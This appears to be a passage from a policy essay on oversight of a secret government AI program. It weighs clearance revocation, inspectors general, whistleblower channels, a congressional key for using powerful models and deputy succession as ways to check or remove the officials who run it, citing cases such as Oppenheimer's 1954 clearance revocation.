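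Presidents can also remove an operator more quietly by having the operator's security clearance revoked, since nobody can run a secret program without one. Courts have rarely second-guessed the government's reasons for revoking a clearance since a 1988 Supreme Court decision. In 1949, Oppenheimer led a committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in June 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, and relied heavily on associations that Groves had known about in 1943. At the hearing, Groves defended his wartime decision to clear Oppenheimer but said he wouldn't clear him under the newer rules. In 2022, the energy secretary voided the revocation because the process had been flawed.

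Suspending a clearance takes minutes, so it is the best way to stop an operator who may be working for a rival, but it is also the easiest to abuse. The program could allow an immediate suspension but require a small panel to review the evidence within, say, ten days. At least one member should come from outside the executive branch.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, barely slow the work because they can examine records while it continues. They report to Congress as well as to their agency. But they can only recommend removing someone, and an AI program's inspector general would need the same scarce technical staff as everyone else. They are also easy to fire. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

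Whistleblower protection slows a program even less, since a complaint doesn't stop a training run, as a successful appeal through a dissent channel might. Under the law for intelligence staff, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress. Three weeks is quick for handling a scandal but could be too long if the head of the program is planning to misuse a model within days. The agency's head can also hold up a complaint. In 2019, the acting intelligence director initially withheld one about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent.

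That case shows a gap in all these remedies, because the president appoints or can fire nearly everyone involved. If the president and the program's head are working together, only Congress, the courts or staff who refuse to cooperate can stop them. Impeachment requires two-thirds of the Senate to convict and usually takes weeks. Congress could instead require its own staff to hold one of the keys needed to use the most powerful models outside the program. This would delay every such use, perhaps by an hour if someone was always on duty. It would also give Congress part of the president's control over military operations, which a president would almost certainly challenge in court.

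Removing the head of the program is also less disruptive if a successor is ready. A new head who needed three months to learn the program would use up much of an eight-month lead. Everyone would know this and be tempted to put up with a bad head. A deputy who attends every major meeting, sees the intelligence the head sees and runs the program for a week every few months could take over the same day.
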